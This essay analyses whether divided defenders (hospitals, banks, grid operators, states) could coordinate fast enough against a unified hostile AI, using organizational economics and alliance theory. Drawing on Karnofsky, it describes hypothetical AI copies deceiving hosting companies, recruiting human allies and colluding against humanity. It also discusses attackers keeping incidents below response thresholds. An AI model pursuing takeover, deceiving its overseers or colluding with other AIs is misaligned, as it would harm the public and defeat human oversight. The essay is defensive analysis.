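# Can Separate Institutions Coordinate Fast Enough to Defend Against a Single AI Adversary?

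## The claim that a unified attacker beats divided defenders

If an AI system turned hostile, the job of stopping it would be split among government agencies, private companies and states, each with its own budget, interests and right to decide. Some writers on AI safety think an attacker acting as one agent would beat these defenders even if they had more money, machines and people, because they would take too long to coordinate. Others think the institutions could contain the attacker without merging, provided they prepared early enough.

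Suppose one AI system attacks hospitals, banks and power companies in several countries on the same morning. A hospital loses access to its patient records, a bank in another country notices transfers that nobody ordered, and a grid operator in a third gets false readings from its control software. Each calls its own security contractor and its own national authority, and each has reasons to keep quiet. The hospital worries about its patients' privacy, and the bank worries about a run on deposits. None of them can tell that the three events are connected, and even if they could, nobody has the authority to direct all three. The attacker planned the events as one operation, so it can time the power cut for the hour when the hospital starts restoring its records.

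Parts of this case are already familiar. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reported an FBI statement of 5 December that hackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against organizations in several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide. Earlier that week, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, on federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure operators. The FBI attributed the campaigns to "malicious cyber actors", whom it did not identify. A single AI system pursuing its own plan against all these targets is still hypothetical.

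A defensive coalition is a set of agencies, firms or states that defend against a common attacker while remaining independent. Coordination overhead is the time and effort that separate parties spend informing, persuading and waiting for one another, and the resulting loss in the quality of their actions. It includes the hours before a bank and a hospital compare notes, and the bad decisions each makes in the meantime. A unified attacker has parts that share one goal and one plan and don't need to bargain with each other. How well real AI systems fit that description is an open question. A decisive advantage is a lead large enough to defeat all opponents combined, not just to increase their losses.

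### Drexler's well-prepared world

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that divided defenders can withstand a unified attacker. He expected advanced AI to take the form of a growing collection of services, rather than the single agent with its own goals that people often imagine. Each service would do bounded tasks, and some would develop further services. Superintelligent-level ability (ability far beyond any human's) can then exist before anyone builds a superintelligent agent, and the defenders can have it first.

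Drexler's argument depends on a distinction between great capability and capability that nobody else has. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed "cognitive superpowers" such as hacking, strategic planning and social manipulation. By his definition, an agent has a superpower only if its abilities "substantially exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of the global civilization", so at most one agent can hold a given superpower at a time. Drexler uses "supercapabilities" for abilities that are enormous by present standards, whether or not others have them. An AI that finds software flaws a thousand times faster than today's best experts has a supercapability, but it has no superpower if the hospital, the bank and the grid operator run equally good systems over their own code. Drexler accepts that AI applied to AI research could open a large gap between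 the leading developer and the next, and that such a gap could be decisive, but he denies that the gap follows from high intelligence by itself.

He then sets out four steps by which a world with these services could prepare for hostile agents:

1. Defenders run a design contest in advance. Red teams with superintelligent-level tools invent attacks and blue teams invent defences. The simulations lean towards the attacker in what they allow it to do, while the defence gets far larger resources, so that the surviving designs have an ample margin of safety.
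2. They deploy the resulting security services before anyone needs them, with more physical and computing resources than the contest showed to be necessary.
3. They keep up surveillance of physical means, enough to put a reliable upper limit on what an untrusted actor could physically do.
4. They act on that information to forestall threats. Crude measures would require harsh restrictions on everyone; better-designed ones could be milder.

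None of this requires the defence to be one agent. In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler describes an arrangement in which competing planners make proposals, people choose among them with AI advice, specialized systems carry out limited tasks, and monitors report problems. He compares it to the institutions that put spacecraft on the Moon.

Drexler's argument is weakest on preparation, which he describes as "unopposed" while explicitly setting aside "thorny, path-dependent questions of human perceptions, preferences, objectives, opportunities, and actions". Rival states and firms would have to agree to build such services, pay for them and submit to their surveillance. Getting them to agree is itself a coordination problem, possibly a harder one than responding to an attack. Drexler moves the coordination from the hours after an attack to the years before it, which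 allows more time, but the coordination is still necessary. He is more careful in his later essay, where he writes that the pressures on governments converge on cooperation, "but not automatically".

### The reply from speed and coherence

In a 2023 retrospective on the report, Drexler wrote that he knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unitary agents would be more valuable or safer than the alternatives. A reader argued in the discussion below it that the commercial and military appeal of unitary agents means someone will build them, so defenders must expect to face hostile ones. A unitary agent gets through its decision loop (observe, interpret, decide, act) faster than an "open agency", Drexler's name for a structured set of separate systems and people. Some people therefore want aligned unitary "guardian" agents that could keep pace, though such agents would bring dangers of their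 own.

The reader then argued that unity should matter more than intelligence. Beyond a modestly superhuman level, put loosely at an IQ of 200, extra intelligence may add little in a conflict because there is only so much data to learn from. The remaining advantages are the speed of the loop and coherence, the degree to which actions in different places and at different times fit one plan. In the hospital case, the attacker's coherence shows in the timing of the power cut, which the hospital could not undo alone, however quickly it responded.

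This is a serious argument, but nobody in the exchange estimated how much longer an open agency takes, or how much delay would be too much. The reader granted that the importance of loop speed was debatable, and made an exception for psychological warfare, which unfolds slowly enough that a slower defender is not at a disadvantage. The reply also addresses only part of Drexler's proposal, much of which would work without defenders having to make decisions during an attack. He notes that some operating systems already come with mathematical proofs of their security guarantees. To the extent that the hospital runs such software, it has less need to coordinate with the bank.

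### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AI could defeat all of humanity without being cleverer than people. He starts from cost estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and supposes that someone builds a human-level AI around 2036. Because training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, the computing power used for training could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. Karnofsky puts this at 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population and more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces. The copies could earn money, rent more hardware and research ways to run more copies on the same machines, so their number might reach billions.

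One objection is that people could switch off the servers. Karnofsky answers that the copies could recruit human allies, deceive the companies that host them or strike a deal with a government, and so obtain machines beyond their opponents' reach. Another objection is that many firms and states would have their own AI, which should produce a balance of power. Karnofsky replies that the balance fails if the AIs on every side prefer to work with one another. This second answer is more troubling for a defensive coalition, because the systems it relies on to detect an attack might take part in it.

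But Karnofsky assumes that the AI copies would work together against humanity, and from that premise shows that they could win. Several hundred million copies would form a larger organization than people have ever run, and if they had to inform and persuade one another, coordination would take them time and effort too. Asked about this, he said there was no clear answer to whether AIs would share goals or find it easier to coordinate with each other than with humans, though he thought both reasonably likely if similar processes had produced the AIs. Shulman's earlier paper, *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, gives a reason to expect unity among software emulations of human brains. It argues that evolutionary pressures would favour groups of related copies whose members were willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. Current AI systems are not brain emulations,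 so the argument applies to them only partly.

### Four parts of the claim

The case for the unified attacker bundles together four propositions, and any of them could be false while the others are true.

Communication takes time and effort. The hospital's technicians must work out what they have seen, put it into a form the bank can use, and find someone at the bank to send it to. If this takes too much time and effort, even organizations that want exactly the same thing will act late or in ways that do not fit together.

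The defenders' interests conflict. The bank may prefer to settle its own losses quietly, although its evidence would help the grid operator. Better communication would not solve this, because the bank can already contact the operator. If the claim is correct, coalitions should underperform most where one member's effort mainly benefits others.

Decisions are slow. Suppose a grid operator knows everything and wants to help, but is not allowed to disconnect a region without a regulator's consent, and the regulator must first ask a minister. The relevant measure is response time, the interval from the first sign of an attack to effective joint action against it.

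People who claim that a unified attacker beats divided defenders tend to assume that the attacker has no coordination overhead. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, pointed out that all the instances of an AI program together could be far more capable than humanity and still lack a strategic advantage, because different parties might control them. Copies running in different places might also come to want different things. The attacker's advantage from unity is the difference between the two sides' overheads. If a coalition needs eight hours to act together and the attacker needs six to reconcile its own parts, the attacker gains two hours.

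### Why faster does not mean decisive

Suppose all four propositions are true. The attacker then acts sooner and more coherently than the coalition, and it still may not win.

Bostrom's term for winning is "decisive strategic advantage". Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, quotes the definition as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable [an AI] to achieve complete world domination". An attacker could lose and still have what Sotala calls a "major strategic advantage", which is enough to cause a global catastrophe with ten million or more deaths.

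A slow response can decide who wins if the attacker uses its early gains to do more damage later. If a coalition needs ten days to agree on a response, and an attacker disables one per cent of its infrastructure each day, the coalition loses a tenth of its infrastructure before it responds. That is a disaster, but the coalition can still fight with the rest, and a faster response would have reduced the losses without changing who won. The result is different if the attacker uses each day's gains to double the next day's damage. It disables one per cent on the first day, two on the second and four on the third. By the end of the sixth day it has disabled 63 per cent, and it disables the rest on the seventh, before the coalition has agreed on a response.

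A head start can also become permanent if the attacker uses it to cause irreversible harm, and reacting faster may not help the defenders much in that case. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models the financial system and finds that defensive AI focused on detection and response can manage ordinary losses but not irreversible, system-wide ones, which only prevention can address. The model covers only one sector, but its result favours Drexler's emphasis on preparing early over the guardian argument's emphasis on keeping pace.

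Whether a lead would compound in this way depends on how abruptly AI improves, which has long been disputed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in a passage reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), thinks it plausible that after a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive". The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in a contribution to Grace's reading guide, thought this unlikely, because new technologies usually spread and a small group with a lead still does research more slowly than the rest of the world unless the lead outweighs its small size. He estimated that a team with a billion dollars would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else. By the same arithmetic, a team with a hundred billion dollars would need a hundredfold jump. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), very advanced AI might be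 decisive against rivals who have only today's systems, but not against rivals who are slightly behind.

Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, proposes a stricter test. An actor has a decisive strategic advantage if it can single-handedly stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own, and would plausibly be willing to do so. In the late 1940s, only the United States had practical atomic weapons. Some senior officers wanted a preventive war while the monopoly lasted, but the idea went no further than a strategy exercise, and the Soviet Union built its own bomb. An AI attacker might not share that reluctance, but it would still need the physical means to suppress every rival at once. Pimpale notes that developing new weapons requires power, materials and slow experiments, that the victims may be able to retaliate, and that secrets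 leak.

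## What it costs separate organizations to share information and fit their actions together

Suppose the hospital, the bank and the grid operator all had the same goal. The bank would share evidence that could protect the grid even at the risk of a run on its deposits, and the hospital would hand over any record that helped. They would still have to talk, write, read and think before they could act together. Garicano and Prat (2011), in *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs*, treat the time and energy this takes as a separate obstacle from conflicting goals. Economists have modelled this obstacle since the 1950s, mostly in firms. A firm can reorganize itself to reduce the time and energy needed, but a coalition of independent institutions usually can't, so the models somewhat understate how hard it is for the defenders to coordinate.

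### Channels and hubs

If n institutions all talk to each other directly, each has n − 1 channels. Two institutions share each channel, so the total is n(n − 1)/2, which is 66 for twelve institutions. If eleven of them instead report to the twelfth, and it passes on what matters, they need only 11. A thirteenth member would add twelve channels to the full network and one to the hub. Each channel takes work even in years without an incident, because people have to keep the contact list up to date, agree on a format and answer the phone at night.

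A hub also reduces reading. When each of the twelve institutions sends a report to all the others, they read 132 reports in total. With a hub, the hub reads eleven reports and the others each read its summary, which makes 22. But the hub does half of that reading. Suppose it can read one report an hour, and each of the other eleven sends one every four hours. Reports then arrive at a rate of 2.75 an hour, and after a day 42 of them are waiting. A warning that arrives then waits nearly two days to be read.

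Direct contact avoids the queue only if each institution reads just the messages that concern it, so the sender has to know which institutions need each message. On the morning of the attack, the hospital does not know that the bank needs to hear from it.

Bolton and Dewatripont (1994), in *The Firm as a Communication Network*, found that efficient networks are centralized. In their model, people need time to absorb messages but get faster by specializing in one type of information. Several people should work together when specializing saves more time than communicating takes, and they should delegate to subordinates only when they are overloaded themselves. The 1992 version of the paper treats restricting who may contact whom as an important way to reduce communication. These findings support giving a coalition a central hub, with deputies in place before messages back up.

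### How delay grows with the number of reports

*Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I* (Schulte and Grüner, 2003) gives formulas for the hub's delay. If a coalition of sixteen people must find the most urgent of 240 incident reports by comparing them two at a time, and a person spends one unit of time on each report, a hub takes 16 + 15 = 31 units. Fifteen people read 16 reports each, and then the chief reads their fifteen results. More staff would not shorten this. With thirty readers, each would need only 8 units, but the chief would need 30, for a total of 38.

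Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, looked for networks that do better. He represented managers as processors of limited capacity, and judged a network by how many managers it needs and how much time passes between receiving information and carrying out the decision. In the fastest design, all sixteen people, including the chief, read 15 reports each at the same time. Then they pair off, and one person in each pair hands a result to the other, who compares it with their own. Repeating this leaves eight people with a result, then four, two and one. The four rounds of pairing take one unit of time each, so the whole job takes 15 + 4 = 19 units.

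In general, P people need N/P + log₂P units to process N reports this way, where log₂P is the number of times P can be halved before one person remains. If the staff grows with the workload, the delay grows only with the logarithm of the number of reports:

| Reports | Hub with the best number of readers | Radner's tree with half as many people as reports |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 32 units | 9 units |
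| 1,024 | 64 units | 11 units |
| 4,096 | 128 units | 13 units |

Quadrupling the number of reports doubles the hub's delay but adds two units to the tree's. Schulte and Grüner showed that the tree is also more accurate when people make mistakes. If each comparison is right nine times in ten, the most urgent of the 240 reports has a 31 per cent chance of reaching the top in the sixteen-person tree and a 22 per cent chance in the hub.

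These results depend on the reports being easy to combine. People can find a maximum or a total by dividing the reports among themselves and combining their results in any order, but that may not work for recognizing that three odd events belong to one attack. Someone who compares the bank's strange transfers with a more urgent case will pass on the urgent case and leave out the transfers, which would have explained the hospital's trouble. The delay also grows logarithmically only if staff are added as the number of reports increases. With a fixed number of people, the N/P term dominates and the delay grows in proportion to the number of reports.

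The best structure for one emergency is also not the best for a steady stream of them. Garicano and Prat illustrate the difference with a batch of four items, which takes one person four units of time to process. Two people in Radner's arrangement finish a batch in three units and can start a new one every three. Three people in an ordinary pyramid, the kind Bolton and Dewatripont favour, need four units for each batch but can start a new one every two. A coalition that has built a quick crisis team may therefore fall behind in a campaign that lasts for months.

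No arrangement eliminates the delay. *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* (Van Zandt and Radner, 1999) describes an "iron law of delay", under which a single decision can take in only a limited number of recent reports, however many people share the work. Suppose each step combines two items and takes an hour. A decision at noon can then use at most one report that arrived after eleven, two after ten, four after nine and eight after eight. If it draws on reports from twelve institutions, at least four are four or more hours old.

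They use a merger to show how pooling causes delay. Twelve separate firms that each have to choose the better of two projects can all do so in one period, with one comparison each. If they merge and look for the best twelve of the twenty-four projects, they need at least four periods. The same applies to twelve institutions choosing between two urgent repairs each. Pooling the list may be worth the wait, since both of a hospital's repairs could matter more than either of a bank's, but it delays the start of work by at least three periods.

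### How many specialists to involve

Becker and Murphy (1994), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, asked how large a team should be. Their workers are identical at the start and become more productive by concentrating on a narrower set of tasks, so output per member rises with team size n. The cost of coordinating them rises too. In their main example, net output per member is

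A·n^θ − λ·n^β,

where A stands for skill and technology, λ for the level of coordination costs, and β is larger than θ, so that the costs eventually overtake the gains. The team should grow until the gain from one more member equals the added cost, which happens at n = (θA/βλ)^(1/(β−θ)).

Suppose each member of a team of n produces 12√n but loses 2n of that to communication. Net output per member is 10 for a lone worker and 16 in a team of four. It peaks at 18 in a team of nine, then falls to 16 with sixteen members and to zero with thirty-six. If the loss per member falls from 2n to n, the best team size rises from nine to thirty-six and net output per member doubles, so improvements in communication can justify much larger teams.

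Becker and Murphy's coordination cost includes shirking and hold-ups (exploiting one's position to extract a larger share) as well as misunderstandings. Defenders who all want the same thing would face only misunderstandings, so they could work in larger teams. One of the examples involves no conflict: most pediatricians don't specialize in a single disease, although they would learn more about it if they did, because parents often don't know what is wrong with their child and would have to visit several specialists. The hospital under attack likewise cannot tell whether it needs an expert on ransomware, power supplies or its records software, and calling all three takes time.

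The model is less useful for deciding how large a coalition should be. Becker and Murphy assume that teams are efficient, but concede that competition may not make them so when the members work for different firms. A defensive coalition has even less control over its size, because the attacker chooses the targets. If the best team would have nine institutions and the attacker hits thirty-six, the other twenty-seven still need defending.

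### What a shared picture is worth

A coalition deciding whether to wait for more information has to weigh the delay against the benefit of the information. Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed the standard tool for this, the theory of teams, and published its fullest version in 1972. In Garicano and Prat's description, the world is in some state x, and everyone knows how likely each state is. Each member i sees only a signal yᵢ that depends on x, and follows a rule that assigns an action aᵢ to each signal. The team receives a payoff ω(x, a₁, …, aₙ), which every member wants to maximize. To compare two ways of distributing information, the analyst finds the rules with the highest expected payoff under each, subtracts what each arrangement costs to run, and picks the one with the higher result.

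In such a team, more accurate information cannot lower the best achievable payoff, because members can always ignore it. When members' interests conflict, it can. The theory does not give the cost of the information, which has to come from observation or a model of delay such as Radner's.

Marschak and Radner also used the theory to analyse management by exception, in which members act alone in normal conditions and call an emergency conference when one of them sees something abnormal. Assuming a fixed cost for the conference, they used the theory to identify which signals justify one. Most incident response works roughly like this, so an attacker who knows the threshold can keep each event too small for any one member to justify a conference, even though the events together can be serious.

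Part of the difficulty of sharing information is vocabulary. Garicano and Prat describe a model, developed with Jacques Crémer, in which people can learn only a limited number of words for the problems they meet. They do best with precise words for common problems and vague ones for rare problems. A bank and a hospital have different common problems, so each would choose different words, and a shared vocabulary suits neither perfectly. In the simplest version, each has two words, and the problems lie on a scale from 0 to 1, with the bank's bunched towards one end and the hospital's towards the other. Even with the strongest bunching that version allows, a shared vocabulary adds only 6 per cent to the work of interpreting a message. With a very large vocabulary, the increase is about an eighth. That seems a modest penalty for being able to communicate, although it applies to every message,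 including internal ones.

### Local facts and a common plan

Knowing more about each other still leaves the defenders with a choice between doing what suits local conditions and doing what fits the others' actions. Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, express the choice in a loss function for an organization with two divisions. Division 1 takes a decision d₁, and θ₁ is the decision that would suit its own conditions best. Its loss is

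(d₁ − θ₁)² + δ(d₁ − d₂)²,

and division 2's loss has the same form. The first square is the cost of adapting badly to local facts, the second is the cost of a mismatch with the other division, and δ is the importance of matching relative to adapting.

Let the two divisions be the hospital, which must choose when to restart its records system, and the grid operator, which must choose when to restore full power to the district. Noon is the usual hour. Today each finds out from its own staff that its best hour is either 9:00 or 15:00. Both are equally likely, and one institution's best hour is no guide to the other's. Set δ to 1 and measure time in hours. The joint loss then depends on what they do:

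| Rule | Loss if the best hours coincide | Loss if they differ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each acts at its own best hour | 0 | 72 | 36 |
| Both act at noon | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Each moves one hour from noon towards its best hour, without talking | 8 | 16 | 12 |
| Each tells the other its best hour before they choose | 0 | 14.4 | 7.2 |

Acting on local facts alone is the worst rule, and following a rigid common plan halves the loss it causes. If the hospital and the operator don't communicate, each does best by adjusting its timing only slightly to its own facts. If they talk and find that their best hours are 9:00 and 15:00, the hospital should act at 11:24 and the operator at 12:36. Making them act at the same moment would be a small mistake, raising the loss from 14.4 to 18.

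In this example, talking lowers the average loss by 4.8. If the conversation makes both organizations act t hours later than intended, it adds 2t² to the loss on average, so talking is worthwhile only when the delay is under about an hour and a half. That limit rises to only about two hours if matching their actions matters ten times as much, and falls to 28 minutes if it matters a tenth as much.

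Communication has to be more reliable when more parties coordinate. Wouter Dessein and Tano Santos modelled a team with one shared goal in which each message gets through with probability p and the sender never learns whether it did. In Garicano and Prat's account of the model, if each of n members has one task and matching the others' actions matters as much as adapting to local conditions, a member should adjust to only a fraction 1/(1 + (n − 1)(1 − p)) of any local surprise. When nine messages in ten get through, two defenders should each adjust to 91 per cent of a local surprise. Twelve defenders should each adjust to less than half, because some of the other eleven probably missed the message and will act as if nothing had changed. For twelve defenders to adjust as fully as two, they would need to lose fewer than one message in a hundred.

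### Who should decide

People often assume that where coordination is needed, somebody should be in charge. Kellogg Insight's *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (2008) quotes Jim Ramstad, a member of Congress, who argued after the attacks of 11 September 2001 that American intelligence needed "better coordination of operations and exchange of information" and therefore a single director.

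Alonso and colleagues tested that inference by comparing two arrangements. In one, two managers send each other messages and then decide separately. In the other, both report to a headquarters that gives their divisions equal weight and decides for them. Each manager gives weight λ to their own division's results and 1 − λ to the other's. When λ is one half, the managers want the same thing, report truthfully and reach the best possible result under either arrangement. If the hospital and the grid operator agree on the goal, then, putting someone above them wouldn't improve their decisions. It could still change how long they take to decide, but the model leaves this out by treating messages as free and instant.

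Decentralization is strictly better when managers are only slightly biased, however important matching is, short of the limit where nothing else matters. This holds for λ between 1/2 and 17/28, where each manager counts their own losses up to about one and a half times as heavily as the other manager's. With a greater bias, decentralization is still better if matching matters little enough, so deciding at headquarters is better only when the bias and the need to match are both large.

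The explanation is how much the managers exaggerate. As matching becomes more important, headquarters pays less attention to local conditions and pushes both divisions towards a compromise, so managers overstate their case to be heard. Managers who deal directly with each other have less reason to exaggerate as matching becomes more important, because a mismatch would hurt them both and each becomes more willing to listen. With λ at 0.6, raising the importance of matching, δ, from 0.1 to 10 increases the exaggeration a manager would like headquarters to believe from 3 per cent to 19 per cent. The exaggeration a manager would like the other manager to believe falls from 41 per cent to 21 per cent.

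Alfred Sloan ran General Motors on a similar principle in the 1920s. He left the division managers in control and in 1923 set up a committee where their engineers could exchange information. Alonso and colleagues cite the committee's apparent success, but one firm's history cannot show that control by headquarters would have worked less well.

The advantage of decentralization is also small where it exists. With δ at 1 and λ at 0.6, the expected loss under the formulas is 4.9 per cent above the ideal if the managers decide and 5.4 per cent above it if headquarters does. When managers care only about their own division, the losses are 25 per cent and 15 per cent above the ideal. So a coalition has little to gain from a commander if its members nearly agree on their goals, and more if their interests seriously conflict. The result holds only if the divisions do not differ too much in size,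 but a coalition may well include both a national grid operator and a single hospital.

### When the attacker is large

An attacker made of many AI copies has to combine information too. A shared goal removes the reason to exaggerate, but the copies must still read one another's messages. With 268 million copies (2²⁸, close to the number in Karnofsky's scenario), direct contact between all of them would require about 36 quadrillion channels. If each copy has one report and needs a second to process an item, a single hub with the best number of intermediaries would take nine hours to combine the reports, while Radner's tree would take 29 seconds.

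Twelve institutions using the same kind of tree need five steps, one to read their own reports and four to pair off. If their staff take an hour over each step, they finish in five hours. The attacker has more than twenty million times as many parts and is still about 600 times faster, so nearly all of its advantage comes from the speed at which each part reads and compares. Defenders could remove this part of the advantage without merging if their own software did the reading at that speed. The calculation assumes that AI agents coordinate perfectly, and how smoothly they do so in practice has to be measured.

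Copies that make mistakes would do worse. In Schulte and Grüner's model, the most important report reaches the top only if it is chosen in every comparison along the way, and with 268 million copies there are 28 comparisons. If each comparison is right 99% of the time, the report reaches the top only about 75% of the time.

Whether the attacker gains from pooling its information depends on what it is attacking. Van Zandt and Radner compared one large decision-maker with several small ones that each forecast part of the total. Size was an advantage when the quantities to forecast shared a common component and the loss depended on the average error, because a large organization could use a small one's procedure and spread the cost. When the quantities were unrelated and the loss grew with the square of the total error, organizations above a certain size did worse, because recent information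 about one part crowded out recent information about the others. A flaw in software that every target uses is a common component, so one copy's discovery helps all the others, but knowing the layout of a particular hospital's network doesn't help a copy attack a bank. When targets have this little in common, the attacker would do better to let its copies act on their own, though it would lose some of the coherence that made it dangerous.

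Van Zandt, in *Structure and Returns to Scale of Realtime Hierarchical Resource Allocation*, found that the best size for a hierarchy shrinks as its environment changes faster. Quick changes by the defenders therefore also favor a smaller attacking hierarchy. If the hospital replaces its passwords and moves its backups while the attacker is still combining reports, the attacker's plan relies on outdated information. The hospital can make these changes without consulting the bank.

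## How separate interests weaken a common defence

The hospital, the bank and the grid operator each pay for their own protection and care mainly about their own assets. Each will therefore spend too little on measures that mostly help the others, and may spend too much on diverting attacks elsewhere. The usual measure of the damage is the price of anarchy, which is the total cost when each party chooses for itself divided by the lowest achievable total cost. A value of 1 means that separate choices add nothing to the total cost.

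### Why allies contribute too little

In the 1960s, the larger members of NATO spent a larger share of their income on defence than the smaller ones, and the alliance had fewer divisions than its members had declared necessary. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) showed that national self-interest would produce both results without any difference in morals, although some people attributed them to American virtue or to irresponsibility elsewhere.

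Defence against a common enemy can be treated as a collective good. Forces that deter an attack on one ally usually protect the others at little extra cost, whether or not the others have paid. Each ally buys defence until another unit would cost more than it is worth to that ally. The alliance as a whole would gain if its members kept buying until another unit would cost more than it is worth to all of them combined.

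Olson and Zeckhauser's example has two countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Suppose a unit of defence costs 1 and that, when G units exist, one more is worth 8/G to Big Atlantis and 4/G to Little Atlantis. Alone, Big Atlantis would buy 8 units and Little Atlantis would buy 4. When they are allies, Big Atlantis still buys 8, but Little Atlantis buys none because one more unit would be worth only 0.5 to it. Together they would be best off with 12. In practice a small ally usually contributes something, because free defence leaves it richer and it spends part of the gain on more defence, but it still contributes less than its share.

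Big Atlantis can't easily bargain its way out. Nobody would believe a threat to leave Little Atlantis undefended, because the enemy would grow stronger by taking it.

Sharing the cost of every unit works better. If Big Atlantis pays two-thirds of each unit and Little Atlantis one-third, both want exactly 12.

Members also free ride less when their spending serves their own purposes. A hospital's backups protect it against fires and ordinary criminals, so it would buy them even without a coalition. Olson and Zeckhauser reached the odd conclusion that allies who distrust one another may defend themselves better, because each keeps larger forces for its own quarrels.

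Small members' tendency to rely on large ones can also disappear in all-out war, when a country that receives more help from its allies does not cut its own effort. Britain kept up its war effort from 1941 to 1944 while American mobilization added more and more strength to its side. This gives a defensive coalition only some reassurance, because the preparations Drexler recommends would have to happen before anyone felt in mortal danger, when members are most tempted to leave the expense to others.

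### What the NATO figures show

Olson and Zeckhauser tested the theory on fourteen NATO members in 1964. The United States spent 9.0 per cent of its national product on defence, West Germany 5.5 per cent and Luxembourg 1.7 per cent. Countries with larger economies tended to spend a larger share, with a rank correlation of 0.49, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. Portugal was the main exception, with the second-smallest economy and the second-highest share. It was fighting an independence movement in Angola, which is the kind of private purpose the theory allows for. Without Portugal, the correlation rises to 0.73.

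NATO paid for its common pipelines and supply depots differently, by charging each member a negotiated percentage of the cost. Under this arrangement the pattern reversed, and smaller economies tended to pay a larger share of their income (a correlation of −0.54). This fits the theory's prediction about cost sharing, but the smaller European members also had a private reason to pay, since many of the facilities were on their soil and would eventually belong to them.

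Higher military spending by large allies does not by itself show that small ones are free riding, as Plümper and Neumayer (2015) pointed out in *Free-riding in alliances*. Large countries have wider interests to defend, so the United States would probably outspend Denmark as a share of income even if Denmark never took advantage of anyone. Plümper and Neumayer looked at how the smaller allies' budgets grew between 1956 and 1988, and counted an ally as a free rider if it did not fully match the combined total of American growth and any Soviet growth beyond it. The vast majority were free riders, but the smallest allies were no worse than the middle-sized ones, which contradicts half of the original theory. Distance did matter once they set Portugal aside as an outlier. Allies close to the Warsaw Pact did less free riding, and those with capitals far from Moscow did more.

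A wider test, *Reassessing the Public Goods Theory of Alliances* (Alley, 2021), compared changes in military spending across 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007. It also found little evidence that members with a small share of their alliance's combined income free ride on larger ones.

Kuokštytė and Kuokštis (2024), in *A spatiotemporal analysis of NATO member states' defense spending*, estimated that if all of a member's allies permanently raise their defence budgets by 1 per cent, the member cuts its own by 0.21 to 0.31 per cent over fifteen years. In the data since 1975, the cut in the first year is only about 0.016 per cent. On these figures, free riding slowly offsets some of what allies add to a common defence, but most of the increase remains.

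Recent budgets fit the view that allies nearer a threat spend more of their income on defence. The United States had 52 per cent of the allies' combined national product in 2025 and accounted for 60 per cent of their defence spending, according to Airforce Technology. Yet DW listed six members that spent a larger share of their income on defence than the United States did: Poland, Lithuania, Latvia, Estonia, Denmark and Norway. All but Denmark border Russia. Members of a coalition could not use distance from a border to judge their exposure to an AI system attacking over the internet. They would have to judge it some other way, and a member that has not yet been attacked may think its risk is low.

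### Whose effort counts

Many defensive tasks don't fit Olson and Zeckhauser's assumption that contributions add up, so that a tank from one ally is as good as a tank from another. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* analyses the reliability of computer systems using three cases that the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished in 1983. In the total-effort (or summation) case, success depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, as when a city's defence depends on how much its people build onto one wall. In the weakest-link case, it depends on the smallest effort, as when the enemy climbs the wall at its lowest point. In the best-shot case, it depends on the largest effort, as when the city has several walls and only the highest matters.

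In Varian's model, member i chooses an effort xᵢ to maximize

vᵢP − cᵢxᵢ,

where vᵢ is what a working system is worth to that member, cᵢ is the cost of a unit of effort and P is the probability that the system works. P rises with the total, the smallest or the largest effort, depending on the case. To see how much the case matters, let P be x/(1 + x), where x is the effort that counts, and let a unit of effort cost everyone 1. A working system is worth 4 to the hospital, 16 to the bank and 100 to the grid operator. The table sorts some tasks a coalition would face and gives the resulting reliability.

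| Case | Defensive tasks | Each chooses alone | Joint optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Hours of monitoring, evidence about the attacker, computing power for defence | 90% | 91% |
| Weakest link | Guarding shared networks and passwords, installing a patch everywhere, denying the attacker rented servers | 50% at most | 84% |
| Best shot | Writing the patch, finding a way to recognize the attacker | 90% | 91% |

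When efforts add up or only the best one counts, the grid operator does all the work. This is unfair, but the defence is nearly as reliable as it should be because the operator values it so highly. When the defence is only as strong as the weakest effort, the operator's willingness to do more does not help, because the hospital stops at one unit of effort and nobody gains by exceeding that. All of them may even do less, since each would match a lower effort if it expected one from the others.

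In this example, if each of the three members added a second unit of effort, the total cost would be 3 and the grid operator alone would gain almost 17, so the operator should offer to pay for the hospital's security.

Weakest-link defence is much less of a problem when members are alike. Varian found that members with the same costs and benefits can reach the ideal effort without central direction, whatever the size of the group. When security depends instead on the sum of everyone's effort, the total effort of identical members stays the same as the group grows, although the ideal amount rises. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, ran laboratory games in which players moved one after another. They saw the least free riding when the lowest contribution determined the outcome and the most when the highest did. But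 the members of a coalition of hospitals, banks and grid operators are far from alike. When members' costs differ, each new member makes a weakest-link system less reliable on average, because the newcomer may be the one with the least reason to make an effort.

During a single emergency, the defence can depend first on one organization and then on many. When an attacker exploits a flaw in common software, one capable firm can write the patch for everybody, but each organization that runs the software then has to install it, including those with no technician on duty.

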